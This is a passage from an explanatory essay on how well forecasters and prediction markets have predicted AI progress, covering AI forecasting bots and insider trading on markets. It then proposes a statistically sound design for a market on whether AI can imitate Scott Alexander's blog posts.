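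Forecasters seemed to do better when asked for a number or a date. On 88 such questions, the median forecast's error was 0.096, compared with 0.172 for a forecast that treated every value in the allowed range as equally likely. Error here means the Brier score averaged over every possible threshold, such as whether a benchmark score will be below 10%, below 11% and so on. This comparison is also generous to the forecasters, because the allowed range may include values that nobody takes seriously.

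These scores are all for questions that could be resolved within a few years. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cautions that good calibration on short, well-specified questions may not carry over to vague ones about the distant future. For example, in January 2023 Samotsvety, a group of top forecasters, gave a 28% chance of artificial general intelligence or similarly transformative AI by 2030. Nobody can score that forecast yet, and in 2030 people may disagree about whether such AI has arrived.

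### Which way forecasters were wrong

A Brier score doesn't show whether forecasters expected too much of AI or too little. Most of the evidence on that comes from panels and surveys rather than market prices. In a panel, organisers choose a group of people and collect their forecasts; in a survey, many people answer a list of questions once.

A few years ago it wasn't obvious that people were underestimating AI. Open Philanthropy (2023) describes a July 2021 analysis of 64 resolved AI questions, which found weak, inconclusive evidence that forecasters had expected faster progress than actually occurred.

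The picture changed with a panel from 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute had brought together 169 people, some of them experts in the subjects covered and some of them superforecasters, people with outstanding records of predicting world events. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities they had assigned to what AI went on to do:

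| What AI achieved | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Its score on MMLU, exam questions from many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Its score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level performance at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

These four events weren't independent, since a better language model tends to do better on every test, so it is fairer to count the forecasts as one large mistake about how quickly language models would improve than as four separate ones. If the events had been independent, the chance of all four happening would have been about 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters' probabilities and about 1 in 500 by the experts'.

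The panel was too optimistic about some other technologies. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it actually cost $7.50. Both groups also greatly overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air. Across all 38 resolved questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters were no more accurate than a formula that extended the current trend.

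### Todd's review

In October 2026, the writer Benjamin Todd compared more recent forecasts with outcomes. His *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* covers about 18 months and includes his own forecasts for the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute runs. The outcome figures below are also his.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
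|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems | Todd, LEAP panel: 32% by end of 2026 | 40% by end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd, LEAP panel: 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, measured in human working time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
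| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves an unsolved maths problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem | Survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024: about 2054 (median) | Solution published in September 2026 |

Todd's benchmark forecasts were too low even though he was more optimistic than most of the panel. Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI the most, and experts did somewhat better. Only the heads of AI companies were generally too optimistic. Todd estimates that what they expected within six months took six to 18 months.

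Some forecasts of AI's 2030 score on the programming test were nearly out of date when people made them. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, only the most optimistic quarter of superforecasters expected AI to reach 60% on the hard problems by 2030. If Todd's figure of 53% refers to the same problems, AI had almost reached that level by the end of 2025.

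Mathematics produced the largest errors. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance of AI solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. That is about 6% a year over 15 years if the yearly chance is constant (1 − 0.4^(1/15)). Less than a year later, in September 2026, OpenAI published an AI's solution to one of these problems, Navier–Stokes, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Todd had put the chance of AI solving a Millennium Prize problem by the end of 2027 at 7%. He had thought that AI might do very well on hard problems with known answers and still lack new ideas.

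He gives two convincing reasons for his errors. AI had started to improve faster in 2024, and he wasn't sure this would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged how benchmark scores grow. If a score doubles every six months from 2%, it reaches 32% in two years. Someone who sees it rise from 2% to 4% and expects another two points every six months will forecast 10%.

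Old information can cause the same kind of error. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* describes a survey whose organisers told participants that the best score on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, was 35%. The organisers didn't know that the US AI Safety Institute had already measured 45%, so anyone who made a forecast by adding a sensible amount to 35% started ten points too low.

### How far the pattern goes

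Todd's review is strong evidence about those 18 months, but he chose which forecasts to discuss, and many of them depended on whether the faster trend would continue. If progress had slowed in 2025, most of the same people would have been too optimistic.

Other forecasts from the period were about right or too high. In a survey on AI in 2025, the combined forecast was roughly correct on benchmarks, too low on revenue and too high on public attention to AI, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. The project's own scenario, *AI 2027*, was too low on revenue and too high on overall progress. Todd estimates that actual progress has been 70–90% as fast as the scenario predicted. Most forecasters also expected no large effect on economic growth or employment by now, and Todd agrees that there hasn't been one.

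Forecasters mostly underestimated how well AI systems would do on tests and how much money their makers would earn. This doesn't mean that every forecast about AI should be higher, or that the people who did best on benchmark questions should be trusted on other subjects. In the 2022 panel, accuracy on short-term questions was almost uncorrelated with people's views on long-term risks to humanity.

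Some panel figures look like probabilities but measure something else. A LEAP report originally presented 23% as experts' probability of rapid AI progress by 2030. Critics objected that the panel had answered a different question, and the institute corrected the wording. A discussion of *Introducing LEAP* explains that the average expert thought 23% of panel members would say in 2030 that events had most closely resembled the rapid scenario. An expert could be certain that progress will be slow and still expect 23% of her colleagues to disagree.

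### Low forecasts and high prices

Forecasts of benchmark scores were too low, yet Expertium found Manifold's opening prices too high. These results can both be right. Scores can turn out higher than forecast even when fewer YES/NO questions resolve YES than their prices imply, because the share that resolve YES depends on which questions people asked.

Suppose an AI scores 20% on a test, and traders open four markets on whether the score will pass certain levels by the end of the year:

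| Level to pass | Price | Result if the score reaches 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 45% | YES |
| 60% | 35% | NO |
| 80% | 25% | NO |
| 90% | 15% | NO |
| Average | 30% | 25% YES |

Traders underestimated the AI's score. They gave it less than an even chance of passing 40%, so their median forecast was below 40%, and the result was 50%. They also overestimated the share of questions that would resolve YES, since the average price was 30% and only 25% did. Both errors were possible at once because most of the markets asked about scores that the AI didn't reach.

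Manifold's starting prices probably add to the effect. Many new markets start at about 50%, but the base rate across the site is about 36%, so prices would be about 14 points too high if nobody traded. The average error after three days is 8 points, which suggests that traders have corrected less than half of the gap by then.

Many of the site's markets also have nothing to do with AI. The study includes 6,082 markets on people's New Year's resolutions for 2024, more than it includes on AI, and only 16% of them resolved YES. Their early skill score was −0.277, the score traders would have got by giving every resolution about a 36% chance. Expertium suspected that these markets accounted for much of the overall bias.

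The study does not report opening prices for AI questions separately. AI questions resolved YES less often than questions on the site as a whole, so opening prices near 50% would have been even further off for them. Resolution rules can also lower that rate. As on the Alexander market, a question can resolve NO because nobody ran a test, even if the AI was better than anyone expected.

### Traders who already know

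A prediction market's price can become more accurate because people work harder on their forecasts or because someone who knows the answer places a bet. Extra money alone seems to do little to improve accuracy. Decker (2026), in *Do Prediction Markets Create Information?*, used Polymarket's public records to follow people who won bets and then put their winnings into other markets where they were already active. Given the prices they had paid, winning was largely luck, so their winnings added money to the other markets without adding knowledge. In the short run, this money changed neither prices nor accuracy. Decker doesn't rule out that larger markets attract better forecasters over time.

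Some traders in a May 2023 Manifold market on AI had advance knowledge of the event they were betting on. The Center for AI Safety was collecting signatures for a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Ten days before the statement came out, someone who knew about it opened a market on whether a well-known letter or statement on AI risk would appear by the end of the month. Traders who knew nothing about it pushed the price from 50% down to 10%. Several people in the field who had seen or heard about the statement began buying YES.

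They improved the price but also held it down. Some agreed not to buy above 55%, so they could keep buying cheaply without revealing how much they knew. Others filled the comments with jokes, which persuaded some users that the whole thing was a prank. The price stayed around the middle until the last morning, when a researcher who had signed the statement saw it online and bought YES, raising the price from 59% to 92% shortly before the centre announced it.

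For an event that happened, a forecast of 10% has a Brier score of 0.81, one of 50% has 0.25, and one of 92% has less than 0.01. Insider trading therefore made the market price much more accurate than the public's guess, but far less accurate than the insiders' knowledge would have allowed. One of Manifold's best forecasters was 95% sure that insiders were trading, but he couldn't tell whether they knew the date. He put the chance for May at 55% and lost mana by betting on NO.

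Insiders can also make markets less accurate in the long run by driving away the traders who lose money to them. Suppose a trader offers to sell YES shares at 55 cents on a question that she thinks has a 50% chance. If her buyers know no more than she does, she makes 5 cents a share on average. If one buyer in five is an insider who knows that the answer is YES, she gains an average of 5 cents from each of the other four and loses 45 from the insider, for an average loss of 5 cents a share. To avoid losing money, she has to charge at least 60 cents or stop trading.

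A leak through a market can also harm the organisation that holds the secret. The centre feared that a leak would spoil the announcement and asked the market's creator to delete it, but Manifold had no policy of removing markets for that reason. AI companies have similar secrets, since their staff know what unreleased models can do, but market prices don't always reflect them. The Olympiad market stood at about 40% just before OpenAI announced its gold-level score.

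### AI systems as traders

AI forecasters may make market prices more accurate without any secret information. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, describes the typical system as an ordinary leading model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, with a program that guides it through a long research process. Its developers can test it in a way that is impossible with a person, by giving it only the information available on some past date, comparing its forecasts with what happened, changing its instructions and running it again.

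The Forecasting Research Institute announced in July 2026 that AI systems had probably matched skilled human forecasters on its ForecastBench test. De Neufville (2026) writes in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that a year earlier he doubted they were close to that level, but he has since changed his mind. He works with Preseen, a company that makes one of these systems.

Metaculus regularly compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI programs. A negative score means that the professionals won:

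| Period | AI team's score |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

The latest gap is so small that if the two teams were equally good, chance alone would produce one at least as large 93.5% of the time. But individually, four of the ten professionals still beat every AI program, according to *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026).

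Some AI systems are also making money. The Hindustan Times reports that the forecasting company FutureSearch had gained 6% since June on a $100,000 portfolio at Kalshi, by betting where its AI's forecasts differed from the market price. One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million there in seven months.

The second figure is more spectacular, but the first may be better evidence of skill. If prices are fair, and ignoring fees, any strategy has at most a 35 in 1,940,000 chance, or about 1 in 55,000, of turning $35 into $1.94 million. One person is very unlikely to do that, but among a huge number of reckless traders, a few would by luck. FutureSearch's gain could also be luck, since three months is a short time. But FutureSearch bet a substantial sum, and it also does well in forecasting contests, where a lucky bet can't turn a small stake into a fortune.

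If the profits do come from skill, the AI systems are correcting prices. They can also watch thousands of small markets that no professional would bother with. This could help most with new AI questions, where early prices have been inaccurate.

Many of these traders may rely on the same few models. If those models share a mistaken belief, a dozen AI systems could agree on a wrong price and trade heavily at it, and the market would look busy and reliable to an outsider. Adding more systems doesn't necessarily help. In Metaculus' summer contest, the combined forecast of all 274 AI programs scored 12.1 points below the professionals, far worse than the best ten.

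The contests also cover politics, economics and many other subjects, so they don't show how well AI systems predict AI. A system that learned mostly from older text might repeat the forecasts people made before progress sped up. Or it might do better than those forecasts by extending the latest trend, a method that individual experts and superforecasters failed to beat in the 2022 panel.

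## How could a question about imitating a writer be written better?

Better forecasters can't make up for a question whose answer depends on details that nobody has settled. Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* recommend a check that they credit to Phil Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting. The check is whether a clairvoyant who could see the future would be able to say definitively how the question should resolve. Barnett's questions fail it. A clairvoyant who foresaw every reader's answers in Test C still couldn't say whether the AI had passed, because the rule has more than one reasonable reading.

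Pfau, who created the philosophy market, guessed that a third of AI questions on Metaculus and two thirds of those on Manifold were ambiguous enough to shift his forecast by more than 10%. For instance, most benchmark questions didn't specify whether the AI could search the web. He thought it would be quite easy to halve the number of ambiguous questions.

A better version of the Alexander question might be *Will readers fail to tell AI posts from Scott Alexander's in a test in June 2027?*, with these rules:

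- Before the market opens, a named organiser deposits $8,400 with a third party and commits to running the test in June and publishing the results by 31 July, whatever they are.
- By 1 May, the organiser names the AI model and gives the judges its prompt and any extra training data.
- Alexander then supplies 20 posts that he has finished but not published, each about 2,000 words long, and a one-line topic for each. The AI writes a post of similar length on every topic. No person edits its drafts or chooses among them.
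- The organiser recruits 240 regular readers of Alexander who haven't bet on the market. Each reads one pair of posts on the same topic, without using software or searching the web, and says which is his. Twelve people read each pair. They earn $10, plus $20 for a correct answer.
- The market resolves YES if 128 or fewer readers are correct, and NO if more are. If the test doesn't take place, it resolves N/A.
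- Three judges, whom the question names and who don't trade, decide whether the organiser kept to the rules.

The title no longer mentions depth and insight, because the test doesn't measure them. Under Metaculus' *Question Approval Checklist*, moderators should check that a question's title covers neither more nor less than its resolution criteria.

### Making sure that the test happens

The deposit is the most important change. It commits the organiser to the test before anyone knows how good the AI will be, so traders no longer have to guess what sort of result would lead someone to run one. The deposit covers the readers' pay even if all 240 are correct ($7,200), plus $400 for each judge. That is a realistic amount to raise, given that the AI philosophy competition mentioned earlier offers $11,000 in prizes, according to its organisers' post on the Effective Altruism Forum. The organisers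 also announced a deadline and a dozen judges in advance, and they require entrants to explain how they produced each essay.

If nobody will pay for a test, the question's author can open two markets, one on whether anyone will run a qualifying test by the deadline and one on whether the AI will pass if someone does. This gives each question its own price. Both markets need the full rules, since Metaculus advises against making one question depend on a link to another, which can hide important details.

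On a real-money site, a trader could fund a test with her winnings from the market on whether it will happen. Suppose she buys 15,000 YES shares at an average of 20 cents, for $3,000, spends $8,400 on the test and collects $15,000. She makes $3,600 whether the AI passes or fails, so she has no reason to wait for an impressive AI, and she gains by running the cheapest test that the judges will accept.

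Manifold's *Self-resolving*, a guide to unusual kinds of market, suggests running an expensive test only some of the time. The organiser could roll a die, run the test on a six and otherwise cancel the market. The average cost falls to $1,400, and whether the test runs doesn't depend on how good the AI system is. But traders' expected profits also fall to a sixth, which gives them less reason to research the question.

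Another approach is to avoid cancellation (an N/A resolution) altogether. Manifold's *Will pre-2026 AI out-forecast the Metaculus community?* resolves to its creator's own probability if nobody produces a clear result, and the creator promises not to trade. Traders may then end up betting on one person's opinion. Even so, cancellation is worth avoiding where possible because, as Manifold's *How bad is it to resolve a market as N/A?* points out, it wastes traders' work and makes them less motivated in future.

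### The posts, the AI and the judges

Barnett only suggested using the author's unpublished drafts. The new rules require Alexander to finish twenty posts before the test and keep them unpublished, so that nobody can recognise them from memory. That is a lot to ask, but he can publish them all afterwards, so he loses only some time.

The organiser has to choose the model and prompt before seeing the posts, so that nobody can adjust the AI to fit those posts. The rules allow fine-tuning on Alexander's published work, since fine-tuning made a big difference in the experiment by Chakrabarty and colleagues. The AI may also write fifty drafts, as long as it picks one itself.

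Manifold's *Will AI Research Be Mostly Autonomous By June 1 2027?* cleverly limits human help on a research project to what could fit into fewer than ten short instructions. Its judging is less well arranged. The creator has a $1,000 side bet on NO and trades in the market, so he sensibly leaves the decision to three judges. But he had named only one of them when people were already betting, and traders can't ask an unnamed judge about a borderline case.

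The readers can't bet either, because someone who had bought YES could deliberately pick the wrong post. The bonus for a correct answer is meant to discourage skimming, which may have affected Hanania's survey.

### Why 30 readers are too few

When each reader judges one pair, guessing gives 50% accuracy, so the pass mark can be set relative to that. The next problem is luck. If *n* readers guess, the 95% margin of error around 50% is

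1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5/*n*),

which is about 18 percentage points for 30 readers. If 15 of the 30 are correct, the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 32% to 68%. Reducing the margin to 10 points takes about 96 readers.

A question should not count the AI as passing just because readers don't do significantly better than chance. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) explains that such a result can mean either that there is no meaningful difference or that the study was too small or noisy to detect one. If readers' true accuracy is 65%, a test with 30 readers will fail to find a significant difference nearly two times in three. An organiser who wanted a YES could make one more likely by recruiting fewer readers. With five readers, the AI can't fail even if all five are correct, because guessing would make all five right or all five wrong 6.25% of the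 time, which is above the usual 5% limit.

An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. The organiser first decides how large a difference is too small to matter, and the AI passes only if the data rule out anything larger. The test can show that readers' accuracy is probably between, say, 40% and 60%, though not that it is exactly 50%. To pass, the whole 90% confidence interval has to fall inside those bounds. With 30 readers that is impossible, because the interval runs from 35% to 65% even if exactly half are correct.

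Tomek and colleagues say that there is no universal rule for choosing the bounds. For pairs of posts, an upper bound of 60% has a simple meaning. If one reader in five sees through the imitation and the others guess, accuracy is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5, or 60%. The number of readers needed then follows from a formula in Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, adapted here to a single percentage:

*n* = (1.645 + 1.282)² × 0.25/0.1² ≈ 215.

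The 1.645 limits the chance of wrongly declaring equivalence to 5%, the 1.282 gives a perfect imitation an 80% chance of passing, and 0.1 is the distance from 50% to either bound. Halving that distance to five percentage points would require about 857 readers.

The lower bound matters only if the question is whether readers can tell the posts apart. If 70% of them think the AI's post is Alexander's, they can tell the posts apart, but the AI has still passed for him. The new question therefore uses only the upper bound, as Lakens allows, which reduces the number of readers needed to about 155.

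### Why one pair of posts is too few

More readers can't make up for having too few posts. *How to Run Linear Mixed Effects Analysis for Pairwise Comparisons?*, a statistics tutorial, warns that averaging results over the items in an experiment can lead to conclusions that hold only for those items. In Hanania's experiment, Claude's imitation was close on one article and poor on the other. If he had tested only the first, Claude would have seemed a far better imitator.

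Suppose accuracy varies between pairs with a standard deviation of 10 points, so that about two thirds of pairs are within 10 points of the average. The table shows the chance that 128 or fewer of 240 readers are correct:

| Average accuracy against this AI | One pair, 240 readers | 20 pairs, 12 readers each |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 63% | 82% |
| 55% | 44% | 35% |
| 60% | 27% | 5% |
| 70% | 6% | practically zero |

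With one pair, an AI that readers detect 60% of the time has better than a one in four chance of passing, because the organiser might happen to pick a post it imitated well. With 20 pairs, the chance is 5%, and the pass mark of 128 correct answers was chosen to achieve this. A perfect imitation would still pass about four times in five, even though the mark is close to the 120 correct answers that guessing would produce on average. In contrast, an AI that readers detected 70% of the time had about a 65% chance of passing Barnett's Test C with ten pairs.

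### Choices with no neutral answer

Some choices change what the test measures, and statistics can't settle them.

The question should specify who the readers are. If they have read only a few of Alexander's posts, the AI only has to give a general impression of him. If they have read him for a decade and use chatbots every day, it has to satisfy people who know both his habits and those of chatbots. A commenter on Pfau's Manifold market made a similar point about judges with philosophy degrees, saying that people who know more philosophy have higher standards. The new question accepts any regular reader, which seems closest to what most people would mean by passing for Alexander. The organiser should still ask readers about their chatbot use and report the results separately by how much they use them.

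Allowing detection software would turn the market into a bet on whether AI can evade a detector. An AI working from a prompt would almost certainly fail, however convincing people found its writing, while a fine-tuned one might pass. That result would be useful if the concern is fraud, but it is weak evidence of how the writing seems to a reader.

A ban on software would be hard to enforce, especially as the $20 bonus gives readers a reason to cheat. If one reader in ten secretly used a perfect detector, the readers' overall accuracy against a perfect imitation would rise from 50% to 55%, and the imitation's chance of passing would fall from 82% to 35%. The organiser should probably supervise the readers while they read, perhaps on a video call.

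The author can also supply more or less of the content. If Alexander gave the AI his argument and evidence, the test would measure the AI's prose. If he gave it only a topic, the AI would also have to think of something he might plausibly say. If he gave it nothing, it would have to choose a suitable subject too, but readers might then identify his post by its subject alone. Pfau's rules allowed any amount of prompting as long as the prompt contained no ideas from the same subfield as the AI's own idea.

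In the new question, the AI receives only a topic. An organiser with twice the money could run a second market in which the AI also received Alexander's argument. The gap between the two prices would show how much harder traders thought it was to come up with his ideas than to copy his prose. Neither market would test whether the ideas were good. That would require judges to assess the arguments themselves.

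### Long rules or good faith

The new question is already long, but it could also specify how many consecutive words the AI may copy from an old post, or what happens if Alexander mentions one of the topics in an interview in May. In its guidelines, Metaculus advises authors to define their terms, consider edge cases and name a fallback in case a source disappears. But in its checklist, Metaculus also tells them to remove any complicating detail that doesn't make the question more insightful.

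AI can help find the gaps. Bosse and colleagues had AI agents check whether each draft question was ambiguous and whether anyone could resolve it. After these and other checks, they kept 1,499 of 14,073 questions, and estimated that about 4% of the ones they kept needed annulling, half the rate on Metaculus.

There is also a case for writing fewer rules. *Systematizing epistemics principles for resolving forecasts*, a LessWrong post, compares the choice to one in accounting, where American standards rely on detailed rules and international ones more on principles. Forecasters usually want precise rules, but people who use the forecasts want an answer to the question they had in mind. For example, a question meant to measure the number of COVID-19 cases in early 2020 could end up measuring how quickly governments rolled out tests. The Alexander market had the same weakness, because it was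 meant to be about AI writing but came to depend largely on whether anyone would recruit 30 readers.

Long rules also take time to write and read. In *Ambiguity in prediction market resolution is harmful*, another LessWrong discussion, a commenter argues that many people wouldn't bother to ask a question if they had to be as precise as Metaculus requires. The commenter also points out that every extra condition can make the rules differ more from the headline, as happened with Kalshi's market on student loans.

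Loose rules work best among people who know and trust the judge. A sceptic replying to the post on principles doubts that loose rules would work in a larger group, because wording one person finds clear is unclear to another. *Ambiguity in prediction market resolution is still harmful* asks readers to imagine a security with a 95% chance of following Google's share price and a 5% chance of following the number of hairs on its chief executive's head. Few investors would want this security, even though it would usually follow the share price.

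The sensible compromise is to use strict rules for anything countable and a stated purpose for the rest. Under the principles in the LessWrong post, a question's intent would decide ambiguous cases but not override clear wording. That would have helped with Test C, but not with the absence of a test, because Barnett had clearly specified that the question would resolve NO in that case.

The new question could therefore add that its purpose is to test whether an AI can write new posts that regular readers take for Alexander's. If the AI assembled posts from sentences in his archive, the judges could then reject them even without a rule on how many words it may copy. The judges still couldn't change the pass mark from 128 to 135 just because the imitations seemed impressive.

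### Markets without an observed outcome

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, propose a market that never needs a test. Traders arrive one at a time, see all the earlier forecasts and each give one probability. After every forecast, there is a small fixed chance that the market ends. The final forecast then takes the place of the outcome. The last few traders receive a flat fee, and everyone else is paid for moving the market towards the final forecast. If a trader changes the forecast from *a* to *b* and the final one is *r*, her score is

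*r* × ln(*b*/*a*) + (1 − *r*) × ln((1 − *b*)/(1 − *a*)).

If she moves the market from 40% to 60% and it ends at 70%, she scores 0.16. If it ends at 30%, she loses 0.16.

A forecaster should report her true belief if she expects others to report theirs. If she honestly believes 60%, she should expect the final forecast to be 60% on average, because the possible rises and falls from later evidence should average out. She might still exaggerate to influence the final trader, because the scoring pays more for agreeing on a confident forecast than on an uncertain one. The flat fees guard against this by ensuring that several people make forecasts after her using their own information, which dilutes her influence.

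The number of traders needed can be large. Suppose each trader has an independent clue about the answer that is right 72% of the time. By the proposal's formula, 38 later traders are enough to guarantee that a trader should expect the final forecast to be within one percentage point of her own belief, whatever she reports. The Hanson market had only 25 traders, and their clues wouldn't have been independent, since many had probably read the same posts and tried the same chatbots.

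The proof also assumes that traders are perfectly rational, don't mind risk and start from the same beliefs. Srinivasan and colleagues acknowledge that other outcomes are possible, such as everyone repeating the same number, though nobody would then earn anything for improving the forecast. They leave experiments with their design to future work.

Manifold's guide casts doubt on self-resolving markets in general, because nothing ties the payout to the question. The blog post *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets* (2024) presents random stopping as an important improvement, but notes that if five of 50 traders are manipulators, there is still a 10% chance that one of them makes the final forecast. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) also warns about the power of the last trader, who might ignore forecasts from people with a different outlook. That could easily happen in a market on AI writing, because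 some people are certain they can always spot a chatbot.

In an experiment reported in *Self-resolving Information Markets*, Ahlstrom-Vij compared self-resolving markets with otherwise identical ordinary ones and found that their average accuracy was practically the same. This suggests that people often answer in good faith even when the payout doesn't depend on the truth. The result is less reassuring for a market in which someone has a strong reason to manipulate the price.

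For imitations of Alexander, a real test costing $8,400 is clearly better than a self-resolving market. Self-resolving markets make more sense for questions that no affordable experiment can answer, if later traders will know more than earlier ones. *Evidence Markets* (2026) describes a design that might help later traders know more by letting traders submit evidence, with or without a bet. For example, someone who had shown a few AI posts to friends could add the results to the record.
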